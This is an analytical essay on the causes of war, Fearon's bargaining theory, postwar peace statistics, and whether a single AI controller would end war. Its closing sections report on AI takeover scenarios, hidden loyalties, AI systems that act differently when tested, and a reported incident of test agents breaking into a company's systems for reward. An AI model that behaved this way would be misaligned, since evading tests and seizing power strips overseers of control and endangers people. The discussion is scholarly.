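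There is fairly good evidence that unity made disasters rarer but larger. Ko and colleagues find that the populations of China and Europe fluctuated by similar amounts before AD 600, a period when both regions had great empires and then broke up. After that, China's population fluctuated more. The Black Death was Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome, while China had several collapses, most of which coincided with an invasion or the fall of a dynasty. The estimates are crude, but the pattern does not come only from official counts, since it also appears in figures that smooth out many of the sharpest falls.

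Nobody can say whether unity reduced the total number of violent deaths. If the Ming ruled an average of 100 million people for 276 years, and 3.5 per cent of them died each year, about 970 million people would have died under the dynasty. The 25 million deaths of its collapse would add less than 3 per cent to that. At the same death rate, the Thirty Years' War, with 4.5 to 8 million dead, would account for between 1.5 and 3 per cent of all deaths over a century in a Europe of 80 million people. But these estimates leave out Europe's many other wars in that century and the many other rebellions under the Ming, and historians have no reliable death tolls for most of them.

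## Must competing states fight?

In the Roman and Chinese empires, conquest, rebellion and civil war took the place of many wars between states, so putting a region under one government does not reliably stop people killing one another. Independent states could instead settle their disputes without fighting, and they have a strong reason to do so. Two governments that fight over a province and then divide it could have agreed on the same division beforehand and kept the soldiers, money and crops that the war used up. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) calls this the central puzzle about war.

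### The bargain both sides should prefer

Suppose North and South both claim a province worth 1. If they fight, North has a 0.6 chance of taking all of it and South has a 0.4 chance, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to North and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to South. North should accept any split that gives it more than 0.5, and South should accept any split that leaves it more than 0.3. Both therefore do better than they would by fighting if North gets anything between 0.5 and 0.7.

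The range is 0.2 wide, which is the combined cost of the war. A stronger North moves the range up but doesn't remove it. More destructive wars make it wider. If war cost each side 0.3, any share for North between 0.3 and 0.9 would leave both better off than fighting. The result requires only that neither government enjoys fighting or gambling, and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it.

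In 1959 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that wars occur because no authority above states prevents them. Fearon replies that this explains why states are able to fight, but not why they fight instead of accepting a deal that both sides would prefer. He makes the same objection to the security dilemma, since two frightened governments can still bargain. On the common-cause reading, wars come from the freedom to fight. If Fearon is right, that freedom leads to war only when something also blocks the bargain.

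### What blocks the bargain

One obstacle is private information. Suppose South doesn't know how good North's army is. It thinks North is equally likely to have a 0.6 or a 0.9 chance of winning. A weak North would accept 0.5 of the province, while a strong North would insist on 0.8. If South offers 0.8, it certainly avoids war and keeps 0.2. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 when North is weak, but it gets a war worth nothing to it when North is strong. The low offer is worth 0.25 on average, so South makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

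South has no reason to believe North when it says it is strong, because a weak North would say the same thing to get a better offer. North also cannot easily prove its strength by showing its war plans, because South would use them to prepare.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined yearly battle deaths in conflicts since 1946 and found no general tendency for wars to become less deadly as they continued. They should become less deadly if the only problem is that the two sides don't know who is stronger, since fighting reveals this. In civil wars, the fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Wars between states looked similar, though only 18 of those in the data lasted more than a year.

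Commitment problems are a second obstacle. Both sides know the facts and would like a deal, but one would have a reason to break it later. Suppose the province yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all, and each side loses 10 by fighting a war. North would win today with probability 0.6, but South is growing fast, and from next year North's chance will be only 0.2. A war now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to North. If North waits, South can hand over this year's 10. Next year 90 will remain, and South could get 72 − 10 = 62 by fighting, so it will never have to leave North more than 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 38 to North, so it attacks.

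Both would be better off if South paid North 6 a year for all ten years. South would gladly promise this today, but next year nobody could make it keep its word. Some German generals reasoned like North in 1914, and some writers fear that governments in a race for advanced AI will too.

The same difficulty arises when a concession would change the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad from Finland and offered a larger area elsewhere in return. The Finns feared that giving up defensible ground would make the next demand harder to refuse, and the two countries went to war. The difficulty also arises when striking first gives a large advantage, because neither side can safely promise to wait.

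The third obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three, because governments can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. His example is the throne of Spain, which only one prince can hold. Yet Louis XIV of France and William III of England agreed to divide the Spanish empire in 1698 and again in 1700. The war that followed also ended in a partition, in which a French prince kept Spain and Austria took Milan, Naples and the Spanish Netherlands. A coin toss could settle even who gets a throne if everyone trusted the loser to accept the result, so indivisibility is often a commitment problem too.

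A government above both sides could enforce their promises, but only if both trust it not to take advantage of them. Rebels who give up their weapons have to rely on the government they were fighting. This may be one reason civil wars last longer than wars between states and less often end in a negotiated peace. By the figures that Clauset, Walter and colleagues use, the average war between states since 1946 killed about 93,000 people in battle, and the average civil war about 21,000. But there were 191 civil wars and only 38 wars between states, so civil wars killed slightly more people in total.

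### Kings who did not pay

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that both bears the losses of war and receives its benefits. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits while others bear the losses, though he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. Philip Hoffman puts such leaders at the centre of his account of early modern Europe, where kings took the glory while their subjects paid the taxes and died in the wars.

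This weakens the bargain between North and South. If neither king bears any of the war's costs, the range of acceptable deals shrinks to one, which gives North exactly 0.6. If each king also values the glory of fighting at 0.05, war is worth 0.65 to North's king and 0.45 to South's. These add up to 1.1, so no division of a province worth 1 can satisfy both. On his deathbed in 1715, Louis XIV reportedly told his heir not to imitate his taste for war.

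If this was a major cause of Europe's wars, many of them had little to do with competition itself and came instead from a kind of government that most of Europe has since abandoned. Established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought a full war against each other, which is what we would expect if voters dislike paying for wars. But few countries were democracies before 1945, and for decades afterwards most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems.

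### The European Union

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, so that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries set up this authority by treaty in 1951, and it grew into the European Union, which now has 27 members. No member has gone to war with another.

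The design addressed both of Fearon's main problems. An army needed steel, so officials who could inspect steelworks would notice if a member began to rearm in secret. A common court also made promises more credible. It has no police to enforce its judgments, but national judges apply European law, and a government that ignores the court risks fines and the loss of a valuable market.

American troops, as well as shared law, helped keep the peace. The United States kept about 300,000 soldiers in Europe for much of the Cold War, which protected western Europe from the Soviet Union and reassured Germany's neighbours. But American protection wasn't always enough. In 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Greece and Turkey, both American allies, came close to general war.

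In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would become more violent if both superpowers withdrew. The Soviet Union collapsed the next year, but the members of what became the European Union still didn't fight or arm against one another. Yugoslavia, which was not a member, broke up in a series of wars. This is decent evidence that shared law and prosperity help keep peace. But the Americans never fully left, so nobody has seen how the members would behave without them.

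Discovery continued through all this. Income per head in western Europe grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, much faster than in its centuries of war, though part of this came from rebuilding and copying American technology. A Dutch company now makes the machines that print the world's most advanced computer chips. Governments also learn from one another. Italy and Sweden could watch what happened when Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004, and both brought in their own bans the next year.

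On the engine reading, war itself produces the gains from competition, so a peaceful region should lose its fiscal capacity and its edge in weapons first. The prediction about taxes is wrong, since governments in the European Union collect around 40 per cent of national income and spend most of it on pensions, health and other civilian purposes. The prediction about weapons is more accurate, because European armies came to depend heavily on American aircraft, satellites and missile defences.

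The Union has also fallen behind the United States in digital technology. In a 2024 report, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi put much of the blame on the barriers that still divide Europe's national markets. If he is right, too much division is holding European firms back, rather than a lack of rivalry.

### The American states after 1865

A common constitution and a supreme court did not prevent the American Civil War, but no state has fought another since 1865. The Constitution forbids the states to keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, which removes most of the fear that drives arms races. States can also take their disputes to the Supreme Court, as Kansas did in 1901 when it sued Colorado for taking water from the Arkansas River. Congress can arrange the kind of compensation that Fearon describes. In 1835, militias from Ohio and the Michigan Territory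 confronted each other over a strip of land around Toledo. Congress gave the strip to Ohio and offered Michigan most of the Upper Peninsula, which turned out to be rich in copper and iron.

The states still compete for people and business. New Jersey attracted many large companies with a permissive company law in 1889, and Delaware copied it ten years later. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies moved to Delaware, where many still have their legal home. States also try out policies. Wisconsin set up unemployment insurance in 1932, and three years later the federal government encouraged every state to do the same.

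Competition of this kind didn't protect everyone. Southern states stopped most of their black citizens from voting, and peace between the states didn't help them. About six million black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. They could go because the Constitution let them settle in any other state, a right that refugees fleeing from one independent country to another can't count on.

The United States became the richest large economy in the world by about 1900, so peace among its states didn't stop invention. It is hard to say how much rivalry among the states contributed, because the country also had a huge common market, many immigrants and a single patent system. The states also aren't polities in the full sense, since they have a superior able to command them. They compete under a common law, which makes them closer to Kant's trees than to the states of eighteenth-century Europe.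 The country as a whole also kept fighting wars, against Native Americans and then overseas.

### The space race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and begun to subsidise science and language teaching. The Soviets put the first man in orbit in 1961, and the Americans landed two men on the moon in 1969. The contest also helped create a market for the first computer chips, because the designers of Apollo's guidance computer bought more than half of the integrated circuits made in America in 1963.

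The United States and the Soviet Union had no common law or outside protector, and they avoided open war largely because each had nuclear weapons. In the example of North and South, if each side would lose as much in a war as the whole province is worth, any division is better than fighting. But losses that large only prevent wars that governments would choose knowingly. A leader who wants a better deal can still raise the risk of war and hope that the other side gives way first. John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. He may have exaggerated, but even a 1 per cent risk each year amounts to about a 39 per cent chance of war over fifty years.

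The two sides also fought in other countries' wars. Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans in the Korean War, and each side armed the other's enemies. Clauset, Walter and colleagues report that the war in Afghanistan killed around 30,000 people a year while the Soviets supported the government and the Americans armed the rebels. After the Soviets withdrew, the number fell to around 5,000 a year.

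The space race involved no fighting, but it was closely tied to the fear of war. Modified nuclear missiles carried both Sputnik and the first American into orbit.

### Has great-power war declined?

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, unless one counts the fighting between China and the United States in Korea. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that this is part of a long decline in violence, which he attributed to trade, democracy, international organisations and the spread of reason, among other causes. *Resources*, a short news summary of the optimists' case, reported that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1940s.

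The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed this in *Only the Dead* (2019). In the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*, he objects to Pinker's use of war deaths per head, which measures an average person's risk of dying in war but not how willing governments are to fight. Suppose two wars each kill 100,000 people, one in a world of one billion and the other in a world of eight billion. The second is an eighth as deadly per head, but just as many governments chose to fight.

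Braumoeller instead counted how often one state used force against another and the other responded with force. He left out unanswered attacks after Pinker pointed out that many of them had no chance of becoming wars. He then divided the count by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly reach each other. To tell real changes from chance, he split the record at many dates and checked whether the periods before and after each date differed more than they would if the years were shuffled at random.

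He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he had wanted Pinker to be right. But he found no general decline over two centuries. If anything, the rate rose slowly until the end of the Cold War, then dropped by more than half. The drop is harder to dismiss than the rise, which may not be real because the data for the early nineteenth century cover only about twenty states, almost all European.

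Braumoeller thinks the international order, the arrangements by which groups of states manage their relations, matters most. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Europe's great powers settled many disputes at conferences, and they didn't fight one another until the Crimean War of the 1850s. This Concert of Europe had no government above it, and it kept the peace while its members were inventing railways and telegraphs. But they also sent armies to crush revolutions in Naples and Spain, so some people lost their freedom for the sake of the peace. Braumoeller admits that nobody knows how to design such an order reliably.

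### Why a quiet lifetime proves little

The sizes of wars vary far more than most things we measure. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates this variation with human height in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). If heights varied as much as war sizes and the average American were still 1.7 metres tall, most Americans would be about 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people one at a time could go a very long time without meeting a giant, and might conclude that giants had died out.

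Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset finds that the probability of a war exceeding a given size falls roughly with the square root of that size. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Averages over a few decades are unreliable because one war can cause more deaths than all the others combined.

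Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 could be due to chance. He took the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 and called the deadliest quarter "large", which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then kept the dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one, even though the simulation included no trend toward peace.

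In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent in any hundred years. The postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2018). Clauset, quoted there, compares the pattern to a coin that keeps landing on tails, which looks unfair only after many flips.

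Nassim Taleb estimates in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that a conflict with at least ten million casualties occurs every 136 years on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in seventy years is about 60 per cent.

These results are consistent with some change. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are too few to detect a modest improvement, and he told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought and why might detect one sooner. His test also uses the absolute number of deaths. World population nearly tripled between 1940 and 2003, so if the number of deaths stayed steady, each person's risk fell by almost two-thirds. And he tests all wars between states, while the optimists' best evidence concerns great powers. He thinks the great powers may have become more peaceful while wars became more common elsewhere.

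Other researchers do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis of battle deaths that puts the most likely turning point at 1950, though 1939 and 1965 are also plausible. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks at 1913 and 1946. But its method was set to look near 1914 and 1939, and a standard method without those hints picked several extra dates as well. On balance, the world probably did become less prone to large wars after 1945, but the record is too short to say by how much or for how long.

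### Nuclear weapons and past averages

These data include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the past is a poor guide to how often great-power wars will happen and how many people they will kill. Fear of nuclear war may have made great-power wars much rarer than they were before 1945, in which case Clauset's 43 per cent is too high. But a nuclear war could also kill many more people than any war in the record. If nuclear weapons made great wars ten times rarer and twenty times deadlier, the expected number of deaths would double, even though most generations would see no great war.

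Nobody knows how many people a nuclear war would kill. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used climate and crop models to estimate that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, mostly through famine. Other scientists think this estimate assumes too much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but they don't dispute that the blasts alone could kill tens of millions.

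Nuclear weapons don't prevent smaller fights. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, yet they fought with aircraft, drones and missiles in May 2025. Small fights are worrying because they can grow. Clauset, Walter and colleagues find that wars between states can keep escalating even once they become very large, whereas civil wars of that size tend to calm down.

### Conflict and military spending in 2025

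The most recent figures count against the optimists. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a widely used database of organised violence, recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in records going back to 1946. It also counted 65 conflicts involving at least one government, another high, and about 244,600 deaths from all organised violence. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same database, puts the death toll at more than 255,000.

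The eight conflicts differ greatly, because a dispute needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to be counted. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, lists the clashes between Thailand and Cambodia alongside Russia's war against Ukraine. The war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths, and is already far above Clauset's threshold for a large war. But many of the year's other victims were not killed in wars between states. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 people, a large share of them in massacres in Sudan's civil war.

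Military spending also reached a record $2,887 billion in 2025, or $352 for every person in the world, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. It rose by 2.9 per cent after inflation, the eleventh increase in a row, and by 14 per cent in Europe. The total would have grown faster if the United States had not cut its military aid to other countries.

Military spending takes up 2.5 per cent of the world economy, so even states at peace spend a good deal to guard against war. That share is lower than the 3 to 4 per cent that Britain and Germany spent in 1913, though today's figure includes many countries with no serious rival. Russia spent 7.5 per cent of its national income and Ukraine 40 per cent.

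Arming against a possible war doesn't always lead to discoveries. Algeria spends a quarter of its government budget on its armed forces, largely because of a long quarrel with Morocco over Western Sahara. But it imports most of its weapons, so foreign engineers do most of the learning. The threat of war seems to encourage invention only in countries that design their own weapons, much as it led rulers to build tax offices only where they raised the money at home.

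### Do rivals need war or a superior?

People in the European Union and the American states kept inventing, copying and moving without any war between their governments, which fits the view that war is a by-product of competition. The view that war is the engine of competition holds mainly for weapons and for projects like the moon landings, which governments would hardly have paid for without a rival they feared.

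These two cases are less helpful on whether independent states can keep the peace for long. The American states gave up control of their own defence, and the members of the European Union relied partly on American soldiers. A defender of the common-cause reading could say that both peaces depended on somebody stronger, as Ritchie would have expected.

The Nordic countries are a better case against him. Sweden and Norway last fought each other in 1814. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both sides mobilised, but they agreed to demolish border forts and create a neutral zone. In 1921 Sweden accepted a League of Nations decision that the Åland Islands belonged to Finland, in return for self-government for the islands' Swedish-speaking people and a ban on fortifications. Both bargains made surprise attack harder, and the second found a compromise over islands that had seemed impossible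 to divide. Both held even though there was no government above the parties. Sweden became one of the world's most inventive countries while at peace.

But the Nordic countries were small and culturally close, and had more dangerous neighbours than each other. Large rivals that distrust one another have been worse at keeping the peace. Nuclear weapons have given them a reason to be cautious but have not removed their disputes. The by-product reading requires a lasting peace, and eighty years is too short to know whether nuclear powers can keep one.

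## Would a single AI controller end war?

Nobody can tell how long nuclear-armed rivals will keep the peace, which raises the question of whether the world would be safer without rivals. Bostrom (2005) says in *What is a Singleton?* that the single decision-making agency at the top of a singleton would have at least two powers. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

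The idea of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, or a moral code that almost everyone follows and enforces on the rest. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A single AI controller is a singleton whose power rests on advanced AI, and it could take two forms. In the first, an AI system makes the final decisions itself. Bostrom imagines a machine that people hardly notice in daily life, which guarantees their security and leaves nearly everything else to them. In the second, a person or group rules and uses AI systems to gather information, run factories and fight. A human ruler has familiar motives and eventually dies, whereas an AI ruler needn't die and may have goals its designers didn't intend. The second form could also turn into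 the first, because a dictator who gets every report and plan from his machines may end up deciding very little.

### The argument for peace

A war between states requires at least two polities that can each choose to fight and have the weapons to fight with. A singleton can defeat any challenge to its supremacy, so no such polities would remain under it. If that's right, interstate wars would end, and so would arms races between states, which Bostrom notes are costly even when no war follows.

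The first premise is true by definition, but the second is less certain. Two provinces could attack each other without threatening a controller much stronger than both. The controller could stop them, but it might not care, or it might prefer to keep its subjects divided. Peace therefore depends on the controller's aims as well as its power. If it let the provinces fight, that would count as a civil war, since neither province would be independent. So interstate war would end, but mostly because of how it is defined, and it's more useful to ask what would happen to each cause of war.

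| Cause of war | Between states | Inside the controller's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Each side hides its strength | Ends | Surveillance may find weapons more easily than disloyalty |
| Nobody can enforce a promise | Ends | The controller can enforce its subjects' promises, but nobody can enforce its own |
| Rivals can't divide the prize | Ends | Control of the controller becomes the prize |
| Leaders don't bear the costs | Ends | A ruler may bear very little of the cost of repression |
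| Striking first pays | Ends | Continues if groups or individuals can still get the weapons |

Two provinces that quarrel over a river would benefit from having a controller to settle the dispute, as Kansas and Colorado benefit from the Supreme Court. But a province that disbanded its army in return for self-government would be like rebels who disarm. Only the controller's goodwill would protect the bargain, and this problem gets worse as the controller gets stronger.

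Surveillance would give an AI controller only limited help in judging its opponents' hidden strength. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and 189,000 informers for a population of 16 million, yet the protests that brought down the government surprised almost everybody. The economist Timur Kuran explained in 1991 that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so neither the ruler nor other dissidents know how many would join a revolt. AI might judge people's loyalties better than the informers did, but nobody knows how much better.

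The most dangerous change could be in what factions stand to win. Whoever captured the controller would control the whole world, and the losers couldn't rely on any compensation because the winner could take it back later. Factions that would never fight over a province might therefore fight over the controller.

### When striking first pays

The best case for a controller comes from weapons that haven't been invented yet. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition,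 governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (the Second World War killed about 3 per cent) or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

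One kind of black ball is a weapon that makes a first strike safe. Suppose that a government loses 10 if it attacks first and 100 if its rival does. If the chance of a rival attack is p, waiting means losing 100p on average, so the government should attack if it thinks p is more than 10 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be suspicious. If each side has missiles hidden at sea, the attacker might lose 90 instead of 10, and p would have to be above 90 per cent to justify attacking. Nuclear submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War in this way. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to track.

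A controller that disarmed every government would remove this danger more reliably than a treaty, because under a treaty, a state that secretly kept its weapons could destroy those that gave theirs up. This is an advantage over the arrangements that have kept the peace in Europe.

Disarming governments wouldn't protect against every black ball, though. Bostrom also describes a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be thousands of people. Stopping them all would take constant surveillance of everybody, which a tyrant could also use.

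Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false, which seems fair. His argument is a reason to have a controller only if such weapons are possible and independent states can't manage them.

### Would fewer people die?

A world without interstate war could still be very violent. Rome and China both suffered terrible civil wars under a single government, and since 1946 civil wars have killed slightly more people in battle than wars between states have. One commenter on *Singleton*, an essay about world government on the forum LessWrong, points out that conflicts between states might become conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Another replies that rival political parties are usually less dangerous than rival nations. Both are right about some countries, so the level of violence would depend heavily on which kind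 of country the world resembled.

Governments can also kill their subjects without a civil war. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the roughly 38 million he counted as killed in battle. He later raised the total to about 262 million, partly by including China's famine of 1958–1962 and a very rough figure for colonial rule.

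Many specialists think Rummel's numbers are too high. He collected published estimates of very uneven quality and chose a figure within their range, so wild guesses could raise the result. Tomislav Dulić argued in 2004 that this method had badly inflated the figures for Yugoslavia. Rummel estimated about 43 million deaths under Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, using records opened after the Soviet collapse, estimates about 6 million deliberate killings, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps.

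Even if Rummel's original total were three times too high, it would still exceed his figure for battle deaths, but that figure leaves out most of the civilians who died in wars. Rummel also counted people whom governments murdered in countries they had invaded, and ending interstate war would have saved many of them. So his work doesn't establish that governments are deadlier than wars. It does support the weaker claim that a government can kill as many people as a world war without fighting one. The government's farm policy was the main cause of the Chinese famine, which killed an estimated 15 million to 55 million people.

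Rummel blamed concentrated power for mass killing by governments and found that democracies rarely killed their own citizens on a large scale. On his account, a world government might be quite safe if it were a democratic republic but would be very dangerous if it were a dictatorship.

Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which killed around 70 million people. A controller that prevented such wars would save roughly 30 million lives a century on average. But a controller could also kill the people it ruled. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and it took an invasion by Vietnam to stop them. A controller that killed the same share of a world of eight billion would kill 1.6 billion, so a 2 per cent chance of this per century would cancel the lives saved. If there were also a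 10 per cent chance per century of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, preventing both kinds of war would save 130 million lives on average, and the break-even chance would rise to about 8 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a nuclear war, or of mass killing by a controller, well enough to say whether a controller would save more lives than it took.

AI might also weaken one of rulers' reasons for protecting their subjects. Mancur Olson's stationary bandit keeps his victims alive because he has to live off them, and Tilly's kings made concessions because they needed money and soldiers. A ruler whose robots grow the food and guard the palace doesn't need taxpayers or recruits. He would also have less reason to rob people, so they might live comfortably, but he would lose little by getting rid of any group that annoyed him.

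If an AI system ruled, it could kill people without anyone intending to harm them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the main danger is an AI whose goals harm humans as a by-product, for example because it uses resources they need. They are uncertain whether an AI's goals would conflict with human ones in this way. If the goals did conflict, the number of wars would be a very poor measure of how safe people were.

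### Could anyone bring it down?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a world government could make tyranny last. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed control and ruled the Soviet Union and China less brutally. Caplan thought that leaders lost faith in these systems partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A world tyranny would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its leaders would have no freer countries to compare it with. New technology might help it detect dissent, choose loyal successors and keep its leaders alive longer.

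Caplan put a 5 per cent chance on a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and then lasting for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. These are one economist's guesses, but the last figure is 250 times the second, so he clearly thought having many countries was the best protection.

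*Singleton* offers a more hopeful reading of history, in which dictatorships aren't very stable and severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders, though it describes this as an informal impression that needs proper study. It also raises the question of whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have collapsed if so many people hadn't been able to leave, which is close to Caplan's point.

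AI could remove several weaknesses that brought down earlier empires. With the whole world under one ruler, there would be no outside invaders. News would reach the ruler instantly, so distant officials couldn't deceive him as easily as they deceived Chinese emperors. Succession is harder to fix. An AI ruler needn't age, but it or its owners would probably try to improve it, and each new version would be a kind of successor that might have slightly different goals. A human ruler could order his machines to obey a chosen heir, and they might do so more reliably than a Roman legion. But anyone who could secretly change that order could choose the next ruler.

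Rulers who now fear disloyal generals might come to fear disloyal engineers instead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that the head of a government or an AI company could create an AI workforce loyal to him alone and use it to seize power. They added that AI systems could have hidden loyalties. Such systems would strengthen a ruler if he controlled their programming, but endanger him if he was mistaken about that.

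It is also unclear whether AI soldiers would follow orders. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a machine could pass every loyalty test and still act differently later. They also cite an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of the company Hugging Face. They treat it as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them to get the rewards they were trained to seek. The incident fell well short of a mutiny, but a ruler who depended on such agents would have good reason to worry.

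If engineers solved these problems, civil war might become as rare as interstate war. Their success would also protect a murderous ruler, because a perfectly obedient army would carry out any order. Disloyal soldiers caused many of Rome's civil wars, but disobedience has saved lives too. In August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, and the coup failed within days.

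If the engineers solved these problems only temporarily, the collapse could be worse than any of China's. A world that relied on one system for its food, money and policing might lose all three at once, much as Roman Britain lost the potter's wheel, and no neighbour would be left to help.

### The war to prevent it

Creating a single AI controller might start a war, even if the controller ended war afterwards. A state about to gain an unbeatable lead has a commitment problem because it can't easily convince rivals that it won't use that lead. Rivals who fear becoming powerless may therefore attack first.

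*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this fear. It considers a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, to gain a "strategic monopoly" over the rest of the world. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, its rivals' survival depends on its goodwill. So the rivals will sabotage the project before it's finished.

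"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival can start by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training or damage its chips. If that isn't enough, it can openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the building or threaten other targets. Moving a data centre deep underground would not easily solve the problem, because the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. The paper also gives historical examples of preventive attacks that were considered. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

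Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of sabotage to produce a stalemate. They suggest making the stalemate safer by putting data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what counts as escalation, and letting rivals inspect each other's projects. If they are right, a single controller could come about only by agreement, because any attempt to become one by surprise would end in sabotage or war.

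Critics doubt that the stalemate would be stable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that deterrence could slow AI progress but probably not stop it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead.

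Whether a rival would attack depends on what its leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the factors that make such an attack more or less likely. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), leaders might gamble on an attack if they believed both that their enemies' success would leave them permanently at the mercy of people bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. A government that faces a nuclear power is unlikely to believe both.

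*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) divides the first belief into parts. A rival of the United States might doubt that an unbeatable lead is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to destroy other countries' independence. Suppose a rival values its independence at 100, would lose 30 by attacking, and would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project if it attacked. If it thinks the chance of losing its independence is p if the project continues, its expected loss is 100p from waiting and 30 + 40p from attacking. Attacking is better only if p is more than one-half.

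If the rival puts each of the three chances at 80 per cent, their product is 51 per cent, and it attacks. If reassurance lowers just the last chance to 70 per cent, the product falls to 45 per cent, and it waits. A small change in trust can therefore prevent an attack. If the rival would lose 60 or more by attacking, as it surely could against a nuclear power, attacking is never better than waiting, however suspicious the rival is.

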